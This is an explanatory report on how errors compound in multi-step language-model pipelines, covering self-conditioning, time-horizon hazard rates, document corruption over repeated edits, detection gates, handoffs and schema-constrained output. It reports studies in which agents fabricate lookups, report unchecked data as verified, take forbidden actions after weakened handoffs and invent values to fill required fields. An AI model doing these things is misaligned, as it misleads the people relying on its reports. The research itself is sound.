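A model's accuracy at each step might also fall after a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They counted a turn as accurate if the addition was right, even if the previous total was wrong, to separate new errors from those carried forward.

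Almost every model got the first turn right nearly every time. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best open model tested, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69, so the model's per-turn accuracy must have dropped during the run.

Models might do worse in long conversations because of the length itself, or because their own earlier mistakes in the conversation history make further ones more likely. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still somewhat below its starting level, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns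 to continue the patterns in a text, and a history full of wrong sums is a pattern it can continue.

Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the largest were nearly perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct. They were still prone to self-conditioning, and telling models to check their own answers only partly reduced it. Reasoning was much more effective. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Training may have taught them to produce the correct result rather than the most likely continuation. The software also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, which may help because each turn starts almost afresh. Removing old turns also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning.

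All of these models date from 2025, and firms now commonly use reasoning models, so self-conditioning in this form is probably a smaller problem than it was. A pipeline of separate calls is also less exposed to it, because each model step receives only what the designers pass on, without a long record of earlier answers. It remains a risk for steps that keep one conversation open over many cases, for instance to save the cost of repeating the instructions. In such a step, errors on the morning's invoices could lead to more errors in the afternoon. The firm can avoid this at little cost by starting a new conversation for each invoice.

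### The dispute over failure rates within a task

A firm cannot count in advance the steps an agent will take on a long job, so researchers measure the job's length in time instead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives agents software and research tasks and records how long people need for each. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Firms care more about the 99% point, but measuring it directly takes very many runs, so analysts extrapolate, and the result depends on how the risk of failure changes during a task.

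Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model, in which the hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent that has got this far will fail in the next minute, where minutes measure how long a human would take to do the work. Under this model, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, as in $p^n$ but with minutes in place of steps. The agent's half-life is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It could work for about a third of its half-life at 80% reliability, a seventh at 90% and a seventieth at 99%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

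In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the hazard change over time:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and $k$ determines the shape. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, rises during the task if $k > 1$ and falls if $k < 1$. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. The Weibull curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, and each was the better fit for seven models.

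Twelve days later, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because every model had a $k$ significantly below 1, meaning that the hazard falls over time. If the 50% horizon stays the same, a falling hazard raises the success rate on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones, because more of the failures come early. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could work for almost nine minutes at 99% reliability if its hazard were constant, but for only about half a minute if $k$ were 0.6. METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's, and Ord concluded that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain".

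Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data behind this reversal could not have supported it. A time-horizon curve combines many tasks of differing difficulty, each observed at only one length. For example, in the mixed batch of invoices, the risk of an error at every step is 0.1% for a clean invoice and 10% for a messy one. The messy invoices soon pick up errors, so the average risk among invoices that are still free of errors falls from 1.1% at the first step to 0.25% at the twentieth, although no invoice has become easier. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the pipeline improves as it goes along. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

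Zhao proves that, in a model where each task's difficulty multiplies a common hazard, a fitted Weibull curve with shape 0.6 could come from tasks whose true $k$ is 0.6 or any larger number. That range includes both constant and rising hazards. More data of the same kind would make the fitted curve more precise but would not narrow the range.

Repeated runs of the same task do add information. Suppose the hazard is constant. Succeeding twice at a one-hour task is then exactly as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rises during a task, a single two-hour task is harder than two separate one-hour tasks, and if the hazard falls, it is easier. Comparing the success rate for pairs of runs with the ordinary curve therefore reveals $k$:

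$$P(\text{both runs succeed at length } t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

Zhao applied this to METR's public records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of ten leading models, but the results pointed to one for none of them when Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times were measured rather than estimated.

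This evidence holds only if two runs of a task are independent, short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulties, and a long task behaves like a short one that simply continues. If long tasks are harder per minute, an agent with a constant hazard would appear to have a rising one. Zhao says the data cannot distinguish these cases and suggests running the same task at several lengths. For now, there is no sound basis for trusting an agent more because it has got through the first hour, or for estimating a 99% horizon from a curve fitted around 50%. A firm that needs 99% reliability has to test at the task length it plans to use, with enough cases to detect a failure rate of one in a hundred.

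### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, the experiment closest to a long business pipeline. This benchmark measures what happens to a document that goes through many model edits in a row with nobody checking in between. After many edits, it is hard to know what the correct result would be, so the Microsoft researchers made every edit reversible.

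One of the documents is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation. The researchers first instruct the model to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, they instruct it to merge those files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference is damage, which they can measure without an answer key. They then send the returned document on another round trip with a different pair of instructions, and continue for ten round trips, or 20 edits.

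The benchmark covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography, subtitles, recipes and music notation. It has 310 sets of real documents, typically a few thousand tokens long, and each set includes related files that are irrelevant to the edits, as an office folder would. A program for each field breaks the document into its parts and compares them with the original. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe lowers the score heavily, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms has no effect. A score of 100 means everything came back intact.

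The researchers tested 19 models, and every one of them damaged the documents:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 was half. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so a short trial would not have shown which was better for a long pipeline.

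Extrapolating from the first round trip's loss would overstate the damage after ten. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% on the first trip, a rate that would have left its score at 56, but it ended at 71.5. In a longer test of 100 edits, the losses slowed further but didn't stop, and GPT-5.4 finished just below 60. Because the scores are averages over very different documents, this slowdown has the same two possible explanations as METR's curves. Models may do less harm later on, or the fragile documents may have suffered most of their damage early.

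Document length also mattered. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of 10,000 tokens. Removing the unneeded files raised its score on the standard documents from 71.5 to 77.8. A pipeline's designer can control both document length and unneeded files by passing each model step only the part of a document that it has to change.

Python code was the exception to the general decline. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for delegated work in a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits. For Python, 17 of the 19 models met that standard, and it was the only field in which most of them did. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on text with a strict, repetitive structure, possibly because developers can train them on tasks where a program checks the answer. How well a model writes software is therefore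 weak evidence of how well it will handle an accounts department's work.

The researchers gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse, by 6 points on average and by 3 for GPT-5.4. An agent that changes a single line with a search-and-replace command cannot garble the rest of the file, but these models mostly rewrote whole files, and the tool calls lengthened the text they had to keep track of. The set-up was basic, however. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that commercial systems add checks and specialised tools that it lacks. A firm that computes its totals in code and uses a model only to classify expenses would expose far less of its ledger to damage.

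The scores are also becoming outdated. The result rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026. Models released since the spring have probably improved on that, but 71.5 is far below the 98 that the researchers require.

Most round trips left documents nearly unchanged, but a few lowered their scores by 10 to 30 points or more at once. Drops of at least 10 points account for about 80% of all the damage, even though the averages suggest a gradual decline. Within 20 edits, 38% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55% with GPT-5.4 had at least one such drop. Better models had these drops later and less often, but were no better at avoiding small errors. Weaker models mostly damaged documents by leaving content out, while most of the damaged content in the strongest models' documents was still present but contained errors.

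## How an error becomes harder to detect as it travels

A reader may notice a missing paragraph, but a wrong figure in an otherwise intact document looks like any other figure. How hard the error is to find then depends on what later steps do with the figure.

When the first model step of the invoice pipeline returned €4,750, anyone could have found the error by comparing that number with the scan. The next step subtracted the order amount from it and returned €600, a number that appears nowhere on the invoice. To check that number, someone would have to know how it was calculated and then go back to the extracted amount. Two steps later, the approver read that the invoice exceeded the order because of express delivery. By then the obvious check was whether express delivery can cost €600. It can, so that check would not have revealed the error.

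Each of these steps discards information. Many pairs of amounts differ by €600, so nobody can recover the original figures from the difference without at least one of them. The same is true of a ratio such as "costs rose 8.3%". A sentence such as "costs rose sharply" fits a range of ratios, and an approval records only that somebody said yes. Handoffs between model steps often pass on a conclusion without its provenance, which is the record of where the information came from and what has happened to it since.

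### Planting errors in company accounts

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how much harder errors become to find. A hallucination is a statement by a language model that has no basis in fact or in its sources. Singh and Pawar built a pipeline of four model steps that answers questions about company finances. The Researcher extracts figures from a company's filings, the Analyst computes changes and ratios, the Writer turns them into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Only the Researcher sees the filings, and each later step receives only the previous step's output text.

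They ran the pipeline on 140 questions. After the Researcher finished, a script altered two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The misread invoice was 14.5% too high, just under the 15% minimum.

Two detectors then checked the output of every step. GPT-4o, acting as a judge without access to the filings, flagged anything that looked suspicious. A simple program compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones, taken from the test's answers and evidence and from the Researcher's text before the script altered it.

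| Output examined | Judge | Number matcher | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Almost all of the decline in detection came at the first two handoffs, where figures became ratios and ratios became prose. The Reviewer changed little, and detection stayed almost the same at that step.

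In the final reports, the two detectors together missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). Singh and Pawar describe these as surviving undetected, but they don't report how many were still in the text. Later steps leave out some content, and in another version of the pipeline, 39% of the planted errors were gone from the final report even though nothing had checked for them. Some of the decline in detection may therefore come from errors that were no longer in the text.

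A better judge would help up to a point. Four other models, tested only on the Researcher's output, found between 51% and 87% of the errors. They did better on percentages than on dollar amounts, because an altered percentage often looks absurd. A change like the script's could turn Boeing's cost of sales from $63.1 billion into $71.2 billion, which looks reasonable. Without the source, a model can judge only whether a figure is plausible. All the models in the study are old by now, and newer ones probably have more information about Boeing, but they still couldn't check what one supplier charged for one delivery.

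### Whether timing matters more than method

A gate is a check between two steps that can stop, correct or return an output before the next step uses it. Singh and Pawar rebuilt their pipeline with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran it three ways: with no check, with a number matcher after the last step, and with the same matcher as a gate at each of the three handoffs. When a gate found a wrong figure, it added a correction to the text passed to the next step.

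| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Gates clearly worked, but the experiment can't show what Singh and Pawar further conclude, that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The end check ran after the report was finished. It could detect errors, but it couldn't change the report or send it back. The first two arrangements therefore produced their reports in exactly the same way, and the 2.3-point difference between them can only be chance.

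The same must be true of their quality scores. Singh and Pawar report that the gates lower the score by 0.51 points, but this seems to overstate the loss because they compared the gates with the higher-scoring of two identical pipelines. Compared with no check, the loss is 0.23 points, which is less than the 0.28-point difference between the identical pipelines. The score also measures only consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure loses no points.

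A firm would normally hold back a report that failed an end check. In the first experiment, the number matcher still found 67% of the errors in the Reviewer's output. If someone had corrected all of those, at most a third of the errors would have remained, compared with about a sixth with gates. This comparison combines results from two pipelines, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a fair test would find a gap of 17 points or less instead of 42.

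The first experiment also gives a rough idea of how much the checking method matters. The judge's detection rate was 21 points higher on the first output than on the last. Replacing the judge with the number matcher, which had access to the right values, raised the rate by 20 points on the first output and by 16 on the last. Access to the right values therefore improved detection nearly as much as checking three steps earlier.

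### Why the escape rates don't multiply

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting how many errors get through. If gate $k$ misses a share $s_k$ of the errors, then

$$P(\text{survival}) = s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3$$

Their three gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, so the formula predicts

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 = 10.6\%$$

against a measured 16.2%. They put the difference down to the gates' trouble with reformatted numbers, such as "$71.2 billion" rewritten as "71.2B".

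A more basic problem is that the three rates shouldn't be multiplied, because each is a share of all 346 errors and the gates mostly caught the same ones. Multiplying would be correct if the gates' misses were independent, or if each rate covered only the errors that earlier gates missed. The first gate caught 261 errors and missed 85. If the misses had been independent, the other two gates would have caught about 48 of those 85, but they caught 5. The remaining 80 errors, 23.1% of the total, escaped every gate, more than twice the predicted share. The final figure is lower because at least 24 of the 80 dropped out of the text without any gate flagging them.

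By the third handoff, only 24.6% of the planted errors were still in the text, so no gate there could have caught many. The 89.3% therefore doesn't establish Singh and Pawar's interpretation that an error is nearly impossible to catch once it is part of a narrative. The low additional yield of the second and third gates instead shows that repeating the same check mostly misses the same errors again.

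Their advice to put the first gate directly after extraction is sensible, since the figure is then still in its original form, but they never ran the pipeline with that gate alone. Flagging an error also did not always remove it. The first gate flagged 75% of the errors, yet 70% were still present in the Analyst's output. Most disappeared only in the Writer's output, after the second gate had flagged many of them again. In a third of the 266 cases that the gates caught, the wrong figure was removed but not replaced with the right one. False alarms were rare, at one in 266.

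The gates compared the text with known correct values, which a firm wouldn't have if it needed a model to read its invoices. The firm's nearest equivalent is a second reading of the scan, which has errors of its own. The experiment also covers only one kind of task, and its planted errors are fairly large. Gates that accept any number within 2% of the right one would miss many smaller errors.

### Contrary evidence that nobody uses

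Researchers know exactly where they planted an error, but they have to reconstruct the path of one that arose naturally. Wang and colleagues did this for 95 failed runs by teams of agents, which were mostly answering research questions. Most of the errors entered early, but the median error didn't surface until another 67% of the run had passed.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, such as a search result, a tool's output or another agent's message. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs and left it unused in 60 (88%). In 41 of the 60, the evidence was part of an agent's input, but the agent never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on regardless. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

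Fabrications, such as a false claim to have looked something up, accounted for a quarter of the original faults and typically surfaced after five steps. Misread observations, the closest counterpart to the invoice error, typically surfaced after 8.5 steps, though there were only ten of them.

The annotator was a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which followed a written protocol and had to point to a specific place in the log for each step it named. No human has yet checked a sample of its judgements, but a partial comparison is possible for 88 of the runs, in which human annotators had earlier marked the step that decided the failure. Claude's starting point for the error was within one step of the human-marked step in 59% of these runs. Where the two differed, Claude usually placed the start earlier, often in a plan that already contained the wrong assumption. Contrary evidence is also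 easier to spot when the annotator knows that the run failed, and without the same analysis of successful runs, it is unknown how often agents do use such evidence.

A plain text search found the content-filter crashes, so identifying them didn't depend on an annotator's judgment. After these crashes, the surrounding software issued an answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of the 25 runs that ended with such an answer, the human annotators had blamed an agent other than the coordinator, most often the one that browsed the web. An answer with no record of its origin can mislead investigators as well as users.

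Other research puts less weight on early faults. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. The main problems were that agents failed to correct errors and made bad group decisions, and many of these problems appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. In a discussion, other agents can talk a correct agent out of its answer, which can't happen in a one-way pipeline, so the early-fault pattern is probably the better guide for the invoice pipeline.

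### When later models correct the error

Some errors disappear before the end of a pipeline. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three models on subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, and wrote an improved answer. The researchers split every answer into individual claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how poorly supported it was, partly by comparing it with reference facts and partly by using a language model as a judge.

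In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Jamshidi and colleagues traced claims from one model to the next and classed 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened, 21% as hallucinations that persisted, and 7% as hallucinations that grew worse. About 15% were claims that the next model had deleted or "overcorrected", meaning it had spoiled or needlessly removed something true. Some of the apparent correction was therefore omission, which helps explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the hallucination score improved.

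The order of the models also inflates the improvement. The published averages match exactly only if GPT-5.3, with the worst score, always came first in these chains and Llama 3, with the best, always came third. When the researchers varied the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. Those scores are still better than the 0.418 it averaged when it came first, so later models seem to correct errors, but by less than the headline result suggests.

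A correction rate of a third per step would be high enough to keep errors low in a long chain, but the conditions that produced it were unusually favorable. Every model had the question and the full history, and the subjects were ones covered in training. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, the later steps had neither the source nor the history, and they could not have worked out a company's exact costs from general knowledge. Likewise, a later step can correct an invoice amount only if it has access to the source of that amount.

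### Passing the source along with the conclusion

The obvious remedy is for each step to pass on the source and the original values along with its conclusions. Singh and Pawar did not test this and name it as an open question. Three other experiments tested something similar.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between model-driven agents in more than 29,000 runs. Failures were never silent when a message to the agent that checks the evidence disappeared, but 76.2% were silent when the message arrived well formed with some of the evidence missing.

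They also compared a single chain, where the evidence passed through a verifier on its way to the final decision, with a layout that added a second path carrying the original evidence straight to the final decision. Among runs with damaged messages, 3.3% succeeded in the single chain and 53.0% succeeded with the second path. Swapping the model made far less difference. Scoring explains part of the gap, because in some tasks a right answer without its evidence counted as a failure. That standard is reasonable for a payment, though, since an auditor may have to trace it later.

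A handoff can also mention a requirement but make it sound optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it out. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the next agent asks to send the document. In one set of such weakened handoffs, the receiving agents recognised the restriction 6.2% of the time and chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When the researchers restored the instruction to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it, and what to do meanwhile, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

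The explicit instruction to stop mattered most. When the researchers restored the other three items without it, recognition reached only 40.6%. In the invoice pipeline, "amount not yet checked against scan" should therefore be a field that blocks payment rather than a remark in the approver's note, which is easy to soften or skip.

Sun and colleagues used invented office tasks and set up the handoffs to weaken the restrictions, so their rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. A related fault seems uncommon when nobody provokes it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined summaries that agents wrote for themselves before continuing a long task. Between 1.2% and 2.4% contained a restriction with no basis in the task, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained an invented permission. The true rates could be higher, because the AI readers that confirmed these cases checked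 only summaries that simple rules had flagged.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how to write a handoff. Agents played small text games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or eight agents played one round each and left their successors notes of at most 300 characters. For most of the six models tested, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds.

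The main obstacle was that each agent had only the previous note and its own round to go on. Length mattered less, since the games' designer could state all the rules in the same space. When the writer could consult the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in the games where the loss was greatest. Asking for a better note, such as one that listed what was confirmed and what was still open, hardly helped. Newer models still have this problem. In ordinary chains, these two corrected a false statement in the next note at most a fifth of the time, and repeated it about half the time or more.

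Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the model's working text and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Wang and colleagues add that stored facts should keep their source and uncertainty, because a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified" changes the meaning without showing that anything changed. When they judged which remedy was most direct in the runs they studied, they most often chose a rule against storing unsourced claims, but they did not rerun the agents to test it.

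In the invoice pipeline, the first step could return €4,750 with a cropped image of the part of the scan where it found the number. The mismatch step would receive that image, and the approver would see it next to the amount. The €600 would come with the subtraction that produced it. A crop is better than the whole file because unneeded documents made the models in Microsoft's editing experiment less accurate. These changes don't require a better model, and the storage costs almost nothing.

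Checking against the source depends on the source being right. Zhou and colleagues found that sending a second copy of damaged evidence only repeated the damage, and that no run recovered when the same fault reached every path. If a smudge on a scanned invoice makes a 1 look like a 7, every step that looks at the cropped image may read a 7, and so may the approver. The firm then needs evidence that doesn't come from the scan, such as the supplier's electronic record of the invoice.

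## Automatic checks between steps

Automatic checks between steps differ mainly in the evidence they use. Structural checks are the cheapest and test only an output's form, such as whether every required field is present and the amount is a number. Semantic checks test whether the content is right for the case. They cost more because they must compare the content with something else, such as other figures, the firm's records, the original document or a second model's assessment.

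### Format and schema validation

Model steps usually return their results in JSON, a text format that labels each value with its field name. A schema is a machine-readable description of a valid result. For the first step of the invoice pipeline, it might require a supplier name, an amount that is a positive number, and a date. Checking an output against the schema takes milliseconds and requires no other data. The check rejects an output with no date, or with "about four thousand" as the amount. It does not catch an amount of 4750 that should have been 4150, because both are positive numbers.

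Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between valid and correct outputs in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answer with the right one. On 5,000 sets of text passages, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.9% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were right, and fewer than half of its answers were right in every field. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of values right on the passages, 67.2% on document pages and 23.7% on meetings, even though the models received prepared transcripts of the pages and meetings instead of images or recordings. In one answer about a meeting, a target market aged "15 to 35 years" became "25 to 35".

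The scoring is strict enough that "United States" counts as wrong if the answer key has "American", and so do correct list entries in the wrong order. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scores 88.7% on the passages, and the best score on meetings rises to 46.4%. The researchers work for a company whose model was among the 21 tested, and they switched reasoning off wherever they could. The percentages therefore don't predict error rates on invoices, but all 21 models produced valid outputs much more often than correct ones.

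### Constrained decoding

Validation rejects a malformed output after the model has written it, whereas constrained decoding prevents the model from writing one. At each position, the software works out the set $A$ of tokens that the format still allows. It masks all the others, which means setting their probability to zero, and scales up the rest:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \text{ in } A$$

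Suppose that for the second digit of the amount, the model gives 80% to "1", 10% to "7" and 10% to letters and symbols. Only digits are valid, so masking the letters and symbols raises the 1 to 89% and the 7 to 11%. Both the right digit and the wrong one become more likely, and the 1 is still eight times as likely as the 7.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking disallowed tokens cannot lower the chance of the right answer if the format allows that answer and the prompt, format and preceding reasoning stay the same. In tests of eleven open models under those conditions, masking matched or improved accuracy. Some researchers have blamed constrained decoding for making models less accurate, but the paper attributes most of the losses in earlier studies to comparisons between different prompts or formats.

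Asking for a format can reduce accuracy, however. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic. All six open models did worse on average when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. The request in the prompt accounted for 3.9 percentage points of the loss and the masking for another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy from the request. For the open models, most of the loss disappeared when they solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards.

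*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a far larger loss. A very small model turned 200 requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. Almost all the failures under enforcement were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Every output was valid in both conditions, so the decoder had no invalid content to remove. The drop probably had a less obvious cause, such as a different prompt, or a field order or spacing that the decoder imposed and the validity check ignored.

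Constrained decoding seems to have little effect on accuracy when larger models extract data. When Singh and colleagues switched it on for three models, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. It is therefore a good way to get well-formed outputs, and a firm can test on its own invoices whether it affects accuracy.

### Why "unknown" must be a permitted answer

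The proof by Nguyen and colleagues holds only if the format allows the right answer, and many forms don't allow it. If the invoice date is cut off in a scan and the schema requires a date, every output that fits the schema is wrong.

Usman (2026) tested what models do in this position in *PhantomFill*. One input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Usman asked the models to describe how people had reacted, so any concrete description had to be invented. The models had to answer first in prose, then in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, and finally in a form that required real values.

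| Model | Invented, in prose | Invented, form with a way out | Invented, all fields required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (mostly refused) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (always refused) |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The form had the clearest effect on GPT-5.5, which almost never invented a reaction when it had another option. Sonnet and most of the open models invented reactions about as often in prose as in the form, so the form was not the main cause for them. Adding an "insufficient evidence" option didn't help them much either.

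The type of field mattered too. In a second test, GPT-5.5 received a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, it filled in the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation from the customer, because that field took free text and it could write "no quote available".

When Haiku and Opus refused, they replied in prose instead of JSON, which the next step would reject. Constrained decoding, which forces output into a required format, makes such a refusal impossible. Usman ran five open models with constrained decoding, and they invented values in 98% to 100% of trials. Enforcing a format that gives the model no way to refuse can therefore hide a failure that the next step would otherwise catch.

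Some prompts tell the model to enter a value even when it can't find one. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, tells models to use the first permitted value when they can't find a required one and the schema has no default. If a pipeline's permitted values were "acceptable" and "not acceptable", in that order, a model following this instruction would return "acceptable" when it found no evidence.

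OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may then make things up. The service requires every field to be present, but developers can allow the value "null", meaning empty.

A minimum list length creates the same pressure. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) asked eight open models to list items, such as the requests in an email, from real documents that contained fewer items than the schema demanded. Without a minimum, 34.5% of the lists were too long. A minimum of three or five in the schema raised the share to 55.4%, and enforcing it in the decoder raised it to 90.1%. Allowing "N/A" as an entry brought that down to 51.0%. Telling the models in the prompt that fewer items were fine removed the minimum's effect on average, but they then left out 24.3% of the real items, up from 17.0% with no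 minimum.

In the invoice pipeline, the step that judged the €600 mismatch could return only "acceptable" or "not acceptable". It didn't have the scan, so the right answer was that it couldn't tell. A third permitted value, "cannot determine", would let the code pass the case to a person. The firm should then test whether its model returns that value for invoices that lack the information. *ExtractBench* (2026) counts invented values separately from omitted ones, which is a sensible way to score such a test because the next step can detect the gap left by an omission, while an invented value looks complete.

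### Errors that a design can rule out

Designers can rule out some errors by giving the model less to write. In *PlanCompiler*, Harikumar (2026) tested this on 300 data-processing tasks, such as reading a table, filtering it, storing it in a database and exporting the result. The model only chose from 25 prebuilt blocks, put them in order and supplied settings. Code then ran seven checks on the plan, including whether every block existed, whether each block's output was of a type the next one accepted, and whether any required setting was missing. If the plan passed, code assembled the program from the blocks.

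With a cheap older model as planner, PlanCompiler succeeded on 278 tasks, counting only those it got right in all three attempts. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 202 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 187 when they wrote the whole program themselves. The checks stopped nine of PlanCompiler's 22 failures before anything ran. The other 13 went undetected until the final test because the plan was valid and the program ran without an error but produced the wrong output.

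| Error in the plan | Do the seven checks catch it? |
|---|---|
| A block that does not exist | Yes |
| Blocks whose types don't fit together | Yes |
| A missing required setting | Yes |
| A setting with the wrong value | No |
| A valid sequence of blocks that does the wrong thing | No |
| A wrong database query written as free text | No |

Code can recognise the first three errors, which are structural, without knowing what the user wanted, but recognising the others, which are semantic, requires knowledge of the task. Designers can sometimes turn a semantic error into a structural one. In an early version, a plan that left out the sort direction still ran and could sort a table in the wrong order. Harikumar made the direction a required setting, so the checks caught its absence. This works because the task states the direction. Requiring a value that the input doesn't contain would encourage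 the model to invent one.

The comparison somewhat favors PlanCompiler. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures came from giving a column of counts a name such as "total" or "frequency". The tests required "count", the name PlanCompiler's block always produces. If GPT-4.1 had passed all of those tasks, it would have succeeded on about 246, still fewer than PlanCompiler's 278. The tests also checked only features such as column names, the number of rows and the sort order. Wrong values in the right column would have passed, so there may have been more than 13 semantic errors.

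In Narasimhan's experiment with searches of program code, having the model fill in a form instead of writing the query raised the share of correct results by 15 percentage points for one of the two larger models and by 25 for the other. The agent, which had the most freedom, solved only tasks that the form-filling version of the same model had also solved at least once. Every form from the two larger models was valid, yet more than 40% of the results were wrong. The smaller models gained only three to five points, because between 35% and 47% of their attempts failed before producing a result, mostly due to invalid forms. Constrained decoding might have prevented many of those failures.

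### Business rules

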